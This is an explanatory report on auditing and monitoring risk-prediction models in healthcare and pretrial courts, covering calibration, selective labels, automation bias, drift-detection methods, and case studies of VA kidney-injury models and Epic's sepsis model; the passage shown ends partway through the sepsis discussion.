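# Automated auditing of predictions, confidence and decisions in healthcare and criminal justice

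## What can be monitored in a prediction and a decision

Hospitals, insurers, courts and probation services use software to estimate how likely it is that, for example, a patient has a blood clot or a defendant will miss a court date. The software produces a risk score, a number or category that a doctor or judge can look at before making a decision. Some scores are the sum of a short list of points, while others come from machine-learning models too complex to work through by hand. An audit checks such a system, or the decisions people make with it, against a stated standard. Software can do much of this checking because scores, orders and outcomes are often already stored in databases. How much it can find depends on what was recorded at each step.

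### From data entry to outcome

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a swollen leg. Her doctor suspects deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can kill if doctors miss it. A nurse enters six facts: her age, her sex, her D-dimer blood test result, whether she has had a clot before, whether she has cancer, and whether another diagnosis is at least as likely. The database can record these values, when they were entered and who entered them. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models from these six predictors.

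A model turns the six facts into a probability, perhaps 3%, which can be logged with the model's version. The hospital has also chosen an alert threshold, the score at which the software flags a patient. Yusufujiang and colleagues used a low threshold, 2%, because a missed clot is so dangerous. Some software adds a confidence estimate, which is how likely this one output is to be correct. The doctor then orders an ultrasound scan or sends the woman home. A scan order leaves a record, but the doctor's reason is recorded only if the doctor writes it down. The outcome is the scan result or, without a scan, what happens to the woman afterwards.

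If police arrest a 30-year-old man for theft and book him into jail, some US courts would score him with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports the courts that use the PSA, describes it in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine factors, drawn from his age, the current charge and his criminal history, to produce separate scores for missing a hearing, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest. Four factors count towards the score for missing a hearing: a charge already pending when police arrested him, any earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and an older missed hearing. The software adds up the points and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6.

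APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand and requires the court report to show the man's result on every factor alongside the scores, so this step leaves an unusually full record. It does not require a confidence estimate. The judge may then hear the prosecution and the defence and read the arresting officer's report. APPR points out that the PSA does not recommend release or detention. A locally written table, the Release Conditions Matrix, links scores to conditions of release. The court's case system can store the judge's order and, if the man is released, whether he returns for his hearings.

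Auditors can use these trails to check whether predictions are right on average across many people, whether confidence estimates correctly indicate how likely a particular output is to be right, and how doctors and judges tend to act after seeing an output. The first two checks require data on outcomes, but decision patterns can be checked without it. For example, a court can compare scores with orders on the day the judge signs them.

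### Ranking people and stating probabilities

Suppose two models score the same 100 people, 20 of whom turn out to have the event. They sort the people into the same groups, but the two models give each group different probabilities.

| Group | People | Had the event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30% |
| Middle | 30 | 6 | 20% | 10% |
| Low | 50 | 2 | 4% | 2% |
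| All | 100 | 20 | 20% on average | 10% on average |

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one person with the event and one without. The person with the event is in the higher group in 1,152 pairs, and the two share a group in 336, each of which counts as half a pair. The AUC is therefore (1,152 + 168) / 1,600 = 0.825 for both models.

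A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 20% of the people given a 20% probability should have the event. Model A is calibrated in every group. It predicted 60%, 20% and 4%, and the event occurred in 12 of 20, 6 of 30 and 2 of 50 people. Model B predicted half the observed frequency in every group.

The error matters once a hospital acts on the scores. Set the alert threshold at 20%. Three measures then describe the alerts. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the software flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the event whom it flags anyway. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the event. Model A flags the high and middle groups, 50 people, for a sensitivity of 18/20 (90%), a false-positive rate of 32/80 (40%) and a positive predictive value of 18/50 (36%). Model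 B flags only the high group. Its sensitivity is 12/20 (60%), its false-positive rate 8/80 (10%) and its positive predictive value 12/20 (60%). Six more people with the event get no alert, and an auditor who tracked positive predictive value alone would think model B the better of the two. (Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold gives the curve from which the AUC, the "area under the curve", takes its name.)

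*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using a model for ovarian cancer. If all the model's probabilities were divided by 100, its AUC would stay the same, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a milder example, using a validation study of 2 million patients to compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, and at a threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

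Checking calibration requires more people than the table includes. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 19% of patients had a clot, as in the clot data, a hospital would need over a thousand patients to include 200 with a clot.

Where to set the threshold is a medical judgment that data alone cannot settle. In the ovarian example, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Likewise, a 2% threshold for clots means accepting up to 49 scans that find nothing for each one that finds a clot. An auditor can only ask who chose the threshold and on what grounds.

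### Outcomes that come late, for some people, or never

All these calculations require knowing who had the predicted event. A ten-year prediction that a doctor makes in 2026 can't be fully checked until 2036, when the doctor may well be using another model. The prediction about the defendant can't be fully checked until his case ends.

Other outcomes are known only for some people. The data used to build the clot models included an ultrasound-based diagnosis for every patient. A hospital that follows the alerts will mostly scan patients above the 2% threshold, and it will learn of a clot in someone it sent home only if that person returns to the same hospital. The threshold is set so low to avoid missing clots, but missed clots are also the errors that the hospital will find hardest to count. Courts have a more severe version of this problem. The PSA's outcomes concern people on pretrial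 release, so when a judge keeps a man in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come to his hearings. Statisticians use the term selective labels when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can see. The Pretrial Services Agency (2026) in Washington, DC, which supervises defendants awaiting trial, reports appearance rates of between 86% and 92% in recent years, but these cover only defendants living in the community and shouldn't be applied to people in jail.

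Some outcomes can't be observed. If a doctor treats a blood clot, no one can see what would have happened without treatment. The recorded outcome may also be only a proxy for the one of interest. For example, a new arrest shows that police acted, but it is weaker evidence of an offence than a conviction.

### Confidence in a single output

Models that perform about equally well across a group of patients can give very different risk estimates for one of them. Five models that Yusufujiang and colleagues fitted to the same 6,087 patients had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. For one patient, the estimated chance of a clot was 0% from a random forest, 1.1% from plain logistic regression, 1.2% from a neural network, 2.8% from ridge regression (a variant that shrinks the weights) and 10% from a support vector machine. At a 2% threshold, only ridge regression and the support vector machine would flag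 this patient. Poor calibration of the random forest and the support vector machine explains only part of the spread. Plain and ridge regression both had an AUC of 0.84, yet at the 2% threshold ridge regression flagged every patient in the dataset, while plain regression did not flag 31% of those without a clot.

The scan cannot show which of the five risk figures was correct, because a patient who has a clot is compatible with both 1% and 10%. Risk also differs from confidence. A model may have excellent grounds for putting a patient's risk at 50% if half of all similar patients have the disease. It may have poor grounds for putting another patient's risk at 2% if its training data included almost no one like him. Confidence estimates therefore need a separate check. An auditor can gather the outputs to which the software attached 90% confidence and count how many were correct. This is the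 same calibration check used for risk, except that it tests whether the output was correct instead of whether the patient had the event.

### What people do with the output

The simplest measure of a decision pattern is agreement. Pretrial Services Agency's *Outcomes for Last Four Years* defines the concurrence rate as how often the agency's recommendations at a defendant's initial appearance match the release conditions that judges order. (The agency is also called PSA, but is unrelated to the score of that name.) A high rate is hard to interpret because judges may be deferring to the agency, or reading the same file and reaching the same view.

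The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People with this bias overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it, or they act on the system's wrong advice. Detecting either error requires knowing what the person would have decided without the software, which ordinary records rarely show.

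A trial can show what clinicians decide without a model's help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the error in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, and only 12 went from right to wrong. A hospital that had only the 77.5% agreement figure would badly overestimate the harm, although wrong suggestions may have stopped some pathologists from reconsidering in the other 81 readings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another experiment with pathologists, puts clear cases of automation bias at about 7% and reports that participants were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their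 first assessment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell.

One proposed remedy is to hide the software's low-confidence predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 US clinicians, who each chose treatments for nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, three without software and six with it. On the conditions where the model was liable to mislead, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without software and 50% of the time when they saw the faulty predictions. A second group, who instead saw a message that the model deferred to them, were right 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 62% without software. Their rate of unneeded treatment returned to the level without software,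 but they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that called for treatment, compared with 31% without software.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which outputs to hide. A working confidence estimate has no access to those diagnoses, so it would probably let more errors through. The study also used an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently at a bedside. Its results still give hospitals a reason to log the outputs they withhold and what the clinician did next.

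### One-off audits and continuous monitoring

An audit can take place once, or every few years. Continuous monitoring checks inputs, outputs, outcomes or use as cases arrive, and has a rule for raising an alarm. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, treat the two as one kind of comparison with different timing. A one-off check compares two fixed sets of data, for example from two hospitals. Monitoring compares a moving window of recent cases with a reference period. Where outcomes are available, the alarm sounds when

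m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ

Here f is the model, D_t the recent cases, D_val the cases on which the developers validated the model, m a measure of performance and δ the drop that the hospital will tolerate. With an AUC of 0.84 at validation and a tolerance of 0.03, the alarm sounds when the AUC on recent cases falls below 0.81. The choice of m determines which changes trigger the alarm. If m is the AUC, a model that shifts from A's probabilities to B's will never trigger it.

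Without outcomes, an auditor can compare the distribution of recent scores with that of an earlier period and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. This works the same day, but it detects change, not necessarily error. The patients may be sicker, or a laboratory feed may have broken. The comparison also misses cases where the same facts about a patient come to mean a different risk while the mix of patients stays the same, because the model keeps producing the same scores.

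Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) asks courts to validate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before using it or, failing that, after a year, and again every few years. It also asks them to measure pretrial processes and outcomes monthly, quarterly or twice a year, including differences by race and sex.

### Records that let someone else review a decision

Checks on scores and orders do not show why a hospital bought a model or who chose the 2% figure. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a framework for deciding what an organisation should record so that an outsider can reconstruct and assess both a single decision and the whole process, a property the paper calls reviewability. The framework divides the process into four stages.

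| Stage | Steps | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Aim and justification; risks found and what managers did about them; contracts, including rights to audit the supplier |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data; stand-in measures chosen and why; methods tried and dropped; test results and the definition of success |
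| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Manuals and staff training; inputs, outputs and what the user saw and did; how the organisation carried out the decision |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Reasons for each audit, its findings and any repairs; what the organisation released, to whom and on what basis |

The framework covers the organisation because it is modelled on English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. For instance, a decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A court can test that by looking at which inputs the developers selected, what data they used for training and what staff entered for this person. Cobbe and colleagues adopt this approach without the legal standards, and apply it to private firms as well. They insist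 on records of what staff actually did, since daily practice tends to depart from the manual.

Explaining a model's inner workings is a narrower task. An explanation might show that the D-dimer result raised the woman's score more than her age did, which helps an engineer look for a fault in the model. It would not show that the nurse had typed in another patient's result, that the hospital had bought a model built on data from a different population, or that the doctor's screen displayed a flag but no probability. Cobbe and colleagues also object that explanations tend to leave the recipient to understand and challenge the system, though they still list explanations among the records that may be useful at the decision-making stage.

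Under the framework, organisations should not record everything, because that would swamp the reviewer and endanger privacy. Records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will review them, but the framework does not specify a format. In *Record Sufficiency*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Brandes (2026) offers ten questions that the record of a single decision should answer. He argues that the decider should write the record at the time, because a reader cannot tell a later account from a rationalisation. He also tested how far software can check such records, using 164 deliberately damaged versions of three synthetic records. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including one in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were blank. Any check of this kind would also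 accept a record that is complete but false.

Staff may falsify the records that an auditor relies on. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In 87% of cases their organisations recorded information about the system automatically, and 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and worked in many industries, so the survey doesn't show how common this is in hospitals or courts. To catch it, an auditor needs a source that the staff under review cannot edit, such as the laboratory's own log of the blood test.

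## Detecting drift in kidney-injury predictions at US veterans' hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Infections, operations and some drugs can cause it, so some patients develop it in hospital. A doctor who knows a patient is at high risk can change the patient's drugs or order more blood tests. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals across the country for former members of the armed forces. Researchers have used its records to study how well a model for predicting kidney injury performs as it gets older.

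### Seven models over nine years

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models using data on patients admitted to VA hospitals in 2003. The models included logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network. They then tested each model on admissions from the following nine years.

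All seven models ranked patients about as well as before. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a later article that discusses the study, reports AUCs of roughly 0.75. But all seven increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury, a problem researchers call calibration drift. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have detected this drift during the nine years.

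The overestimates grew as the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. By the end, a model that still predicted 77 injuries per 1,000 admissions would have overestimated the number by about a quarter. Patients were also older on admission, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their use of various medications increased.

Overestimation worsened over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues link this difference to changes in how the predictors related to kidney injury. The study covered one outcome in one hospital system, so it doesn't show that machine learning resists drift in general. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) tested seven methods of predicting death within 30 days,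 and Guan and colleagues report that both the regression and the machine learning models drifted there too.

Drift can be much worse than it was at the VA. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001, its average predicted risk for patients in Great Britain and Ireland was 5.6%, while 4.1% died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so the predicted risk was nearly three times the actual rate.

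The 2017 study concludes that hospitals should update models when performance is changing rapidly, not only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule, so hospitals have to notice when performance changes.

### A calibration curve that moves with each patient

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, describe a detector with two parts. The first maintains an up-to-date calibration curve, which shows how often the event has recently occurred at each level of predicted risk. When a patient's outcome arrives, the software moves the curve slightly towards it using online stochastic gradient descent, so it does not have to refit the curve to every past patient.

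The second part measures the gap between the predictions and the curve over a window of recent patients. While the gap is steady, the window can grow, which makes the estimate more precise. When the gap is clearly larger for the newest patients than for the older ones, the software raises an alarm and drops the older ones from the window. The hospital can then update the model using data from the remaining patients, who were seen since the change.

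The researchers report that the detector found drift accurately in simulations and case studies. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, stresses the simulations. In simulated data, the researchers know exactly when the drift began, so they can measure how late the alarm was. But simulations can't show how often staff at a real hospital would face an alarm with no identifiable cause.

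### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Frequent checks help a hospital catch drift early, but they also produce more false alarms. If a hospital tests calibration every day at the 5% level, a well-calibrated model has a 5% chance of failing each day. That gives an average of 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.95^365, which is less than one in a hundred million.

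Tests on overlapping windows are not independent. If each test covers the past 30 days, today's window shares 29 days with yesterday's, so false alarms tend to come in runs. This produces fewer separate episodes than independent tests would, though each may last for days.

The hospital could choose a stricter daily level. Dividing 5% by 365 gives about 0.014%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. But real drift takes longer to trigger the alarm, and the guarantee covers only that year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, raises a similar objection to ADWIN, a widely used detector with an adaptive window. ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within any one window, but it makes more comparisons as data accumulate, and the limit does not cover all of them together.

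### The CUSUM chart

One remedy is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from factory quality control that adds up small discrepancies until the total is large enough to signal a problem. Page introduced it in 1954, and in 2000 Steiner and colleagues adapted it to monitor surgical deaths, adjusting for how ill each patient was. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extend it to the calibration of any model that predicts a yes-or-no event. The chart needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so a hospital could use it to check a supplier's model without knowing how the model works. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues claim that the 2020 detector works only for logistic regression, but Davis and colleagues present their methods as suitable for many kinds of model.

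The auditor first checks that the model is calibrated, and recalibrates it if not. Next comes a choice of the smallest error worth catching quickly, such as a doubling of the odds. If the model gives a patient a 10% risk, the odds are 1 to 9, and doubling them gives a risk of 18.2%. When the patient's outcome arrives, the auditor calculates

W = ln(probability of this outcome at 18.2% ÷ probability of this outcome at 10%)

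For a patient who has the event, W is ln(0.182/0.10) ≈ 0.60. For one who does not, it is ln(0.818/0.90) ≈ −0.095. The running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

One event therefore offsets about six patients without one. If the model is right, there are nine patients without an event for every one with an event, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If the risk is really 18.2%, there are only four and a half for every one, and the total climbs.

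The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, which Franck and colleagues set by simulation. At each time point, software simulates thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the current predictions are correct, and calculates the total for each set. The limit is the value that only a small fraction α of these totals exceed. Because each simulation uses the latest predictions, the limit adjusts when the hospital starts to see sicker patients.

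In simulations with α = 0.005, a calibrated model went an average of 205 to 234 time points before a false alarm, close to the 200 that theory predicts. For a hospital that checks once a day, that is a little under two false alarms a year instead of 18. When the researchers introduced errors into the predictions, the alarm came after an average of 14 to 43 time points. A hospital should expect a longer delay, because the simulated risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, while kidney injury affects about 7% of admissions. If the odds double, a patient at 7% risk provides less than half as much evidence of the change as a patient at 50%.

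The paper's main practical test used photographs. The researchers trained a network to tell vehicles from animals, but left out all birds and aeroplanes. They recalibrated it and began monitoring on pictures of the familiar kinds. Birds and aeroplanes first appeared at the 3,501st picture, and the chart signalled at the 3,533rd. The researchers had set the share of birds and aeroplanes at half of all later pictures, and they note that in practice new cases may arrive gradually and take longer to detect.

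The test also showed that each chart detects only one type of error. Charts set for risks that were too low, or for predictions that were too extreme, caught the change, but those set for the opposite errors missed it. At the VA, where the models overestimated risk, the auditor would have needed a chart set for a fall in the odds, not a doubling. Hospitals that can't guess the direction of the error should run several charts, though each one adds false alarms.

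### A guarantee that does not expire

Even a well-designed CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm on a sound model. Anytime-valid monitoring instead limits the chance of ever raising one, using an evidence score that does not grow on average while the model is sound.

This example shows the idea but is much simpler than either paper's method. The model gives every patient a 10% risk of an event, and the auditor suspects the true rate is 15%. The score starts at 1. Each patient who has the event multiplies it by 15/10 = 1.5, and each patient who does not multiplies it by 85/90 ≈ 0.944. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so the expected gain is zero, as in a fair bet.

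Suppose the auditor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. If a sound model had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the hospital watches. In general, a sound model's score ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α, a result called Ville's inequality.

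If the true rate is 15%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.15 × ln(1.5) + 0.85 × ln(0.944) ≈ 0.0122

per patient. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the score takes roughly 245 patients to reach 20. Luck matters a great deal, and some runs will get there in under 100 patients while others need more than 400. Smaller changes take far longer. If the model gave everyone 7.7% and the true rate fell at once to 6.2%, the VA's figures at either end of the nine years, the same calculation gives about 1,775 patients. A national hospital system would see that many quickly, but a small hospital might not.

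The example also assumes that scoring started on the day the rate changed. If the model had been sound for the first 1,000 patients, the score would typically have shrunk to about 0.00002 by then, and it would need over 1,100 more patients to reach 20. The CUSUM chart avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but it loses the lifetime guarantee. Farran keeps the guarantee by combining many scores, one starting at each case, and giving the later ones less weight. As a result, a score that started at the 1,000th case would have to reach about 20 million to set off the alarm on its own.

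Farran's monitor, called PITMonitor, does not ask the auditor to name a suspected rate. It works in four steps:

1. It converts each outcome into its position in the range the model predicted. An outcome higher than 80% of what the model expected gets 0.8.
2. It ranks this position among all those seen so far. If the model's calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely.
3. It divides the ranks into bins and multiplies the score by more than 1 if the new rank lands in a bin that has been unusually full, and by less than 1 if the bin has been unusually empty.
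4. It raises the alarm when the combined score reaches 1/α.

Farran proves that this procedure stays within the false-alarm limit if a stable model's positions are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Hospital data may break that condition, for example if winter patients differ from summer ones. The tests used 10,000 streams of synthetic data, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within the 5% limit, and caught the change in all the others. ADWIN was faster and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams, and it also missed no changes.

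| Type of change | PITMonitor: average delay in cases | ADWIN: average delay in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Sudden in one region of the inputs, then spreading | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN's false-alarm rate of 0.9% was measured over 2,500 cases of one synthetic dataset and might rise over a longer period, whereas PITMonitor's limit would not. That is a reason to prefer PITMonitor, but on these results a hospital that cares most about speed would choose ADWIN. Detectors need this kind of test before a hospital relies on their default settings. With those settings, four of the other six detectors gave false alarms in over 90% of streams, including Page-Hinkley, which is a form of CUSUM.

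PITMonitor has other limits that matter in a hospital. It reacts to changes in calibration, so it would never flag a model whose calibration was poor from the first day and stayed equally poor. It also reacts when calibration improves. Farran tested it on a continuous quantity, not on a yes-or-no event such as kidney injury.

### Waiting for outcomes

Every method so far needs outcomes. Suppose the event in the 10% example is death within 30 days, and the hospital scores ten patients a day. The hospital takes about 25 days to score 245 patients, and the last outcome is known 30 days later. The alarm therefore comes about 55 days after the change, when about 545 patients have received a wrong probability. A hospital that scores 50 patients a day gets its alarm after about 35 days, but by then about 1,745 patients have received a wrong probability.

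The auditor should enter all patients after the same interval. Entering each outcome as soon as it is known would shorten the delay but bias the score. A death on day 3 can be entered that day, but survival is known only on day 30, so the deaths would be entered first and a sound model would appear to underestimate the risk.

The hospital can check its inputs and scores in the meantime. Guan and colleagues divide changes in the data into three types:

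- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients, while a patient with given characteristics has the same risk as before.
- Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, while patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between a patient's characteristics and the outcome.

Software can spot covariate shift the same day. For example, if 20% of last year's patients scored as high risk, 30% as middle and 50% as low, and this month's shares are 28%, 32% and 40%, the low-risk share has fallen by 10 percentage points. Guan and colleagues suggest similar checks on the model's confidence and how often it predicts each category.

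At the VA, such a check could have detected that patients were older and medication use was growing, but not that the models were overestimating risk. A hospital with enough patients may also find that almost every month differs detectably from the last, so the alarm threshold should reflect how large a change would matter to care.

### After an alarm

An alarm does not show what caused it, so a hospital should check the data first. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) shows that a few corrupted records can make a correct model look poorly calibrated. When one record in a thousand had a corrupted value, such as a number in the wrong units, Stukel's test, a standard calibration test, rejected a correct model 12% of the time instead of 5%. With ten corrupted records in a thousand, the rate was 63%. Ebrahim's own test pools patients into groups of similar predicted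 risk, which reduces the effect of each bad record, and its false-alarm rate with ten corrupted records in a thousand was 9.7%. It is a one-off test and would not replace a monitor, but a hospital could run it after an alarm. If the data are at fault, the hospital should clean them rather than rebuild the model, which would do harm.

If the data are sound, the hospital still has to find out what changed. Franck and colleagues suggest asking whether someone has updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of case have appeared. They advise against simply recalibrating, since that would hide the cause. Another possibility in a live system is that injuries have become rarer because doctors heeded the warnings and prevented them.

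Recalibration is the repair that changes the model least, because it adjusts only the predicted probabilities. To bring an average prediction of 7.7% down to 6.2%, a hospital could multiply every patient's odds by about 0.79, which would turn a 20% risk into 16.5%. This would keep patients in the same order of risk, so it suits models like those at the VA, which still ranked patients well. A second adjustment can make predictions less extreme or more extreme.

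Retraining estimates the model's weights again from recent patients, and may add new predictors. It can repair a model that no longer ranks patients correctly by risk, but it needs more data, and Guan and colleagues warn that a retrained model may get worse at rare conditions it used to handle. Using only the most recent patients helps the model follow changes quickly but provides little data, and going further back mixes in patients from before the change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients. At the VA's 6.2% rate, 2,000 admissions would include only about 124 kidney injuries, fewer than the 200 suggested for a precise calibration curve.

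The evidence mostly favours trying recalibration before rebuilding a model. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies tested and depended least on the length of the window. In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) offer a formal test for choosing between updating methods. The test accounts for sample size, so that a hospital does not rebuild a model because of a few unusual weeks.

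Sometimes the right response is to switch the model off. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed at several hospitals, and one of them temporarily disabled its alerts, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Withdrawal makes sense when the model no longer ranks patients reliably by risk, or when nobody can explain the change and the alerts are taking staff away from other patients. But doctors must then manage without any warnings. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of another VA model, argues for finding the mechanism behind the drift, partly so that hospitals do not retire models too early. Charts can't settle whether to withdraw a model, because the hospital has to compare the drifting model with whatever its doctors would do without it.

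### How common monitoring is

There is little evidence on how many hospitals do any of this. Guan and colleagues give only an impression in their introduction, that researchers and companies have just recently begun to recognise the importance of monitoring. They also cite a study of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, 64% of which had no peer-reviewed evidence. That figure covers what suppliers had shown about their products, not what hospitals did after buying them.

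*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the developers of QRISK, the British model of cardiovascular risk, now update it every year. Updating on a fixed schedule can leave a sudden change uncorrected for months.

Hospitals that do maintain a model tend to treat all their patients as one population, according to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study that followed models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023. A single chart for all patients can miss errors that cancel out. For example, if a model starts to overestimate risk by two percentage points for men and underestimate it by two points for an equal number of women, the total number of predicted events will still match the total observed.

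## A sepsis warning whose alerts change the outcome it predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients are more likely to survive if doctors start antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the hospital's records show an alert but no sepsis, just as they would after a false alarm.

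### How an alert reaches staff

Epic released the original model, a logistic regression, in 2018. It turns data in the patient's record, including antibiotic treatment, into a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates about every 15 minutes. The score is not a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 on the revised model does not mean a 60% risk.

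Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert and how staff receive it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists the usual methods: a pop-up that staff must acknowledge before continuing, a score on a dashboard, a list of high-risk patients, a link to a ready-made set of sepsis orders, or a page to a response team. Pop-ups are the most common and the most likely to interrupt other work.

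### The 2021 validation in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the original model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

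With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that the model's purpose was to find patients like the 183, whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would miss more than 67% of the sepsis cases and would not change the AUC of 0.63. Part of the gap between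 the two AUCs comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Other hospitals got similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance would produce. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients instead of relying on the average.

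### Scores that follow the doctor

Even an AUC of 0.63 may overstate the original model's performance. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotics raise the patient's score, and an alert appears at 12:30. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts the alert as a correct prediction two and a half hours ahead, although the doctor learned nothing new from it.

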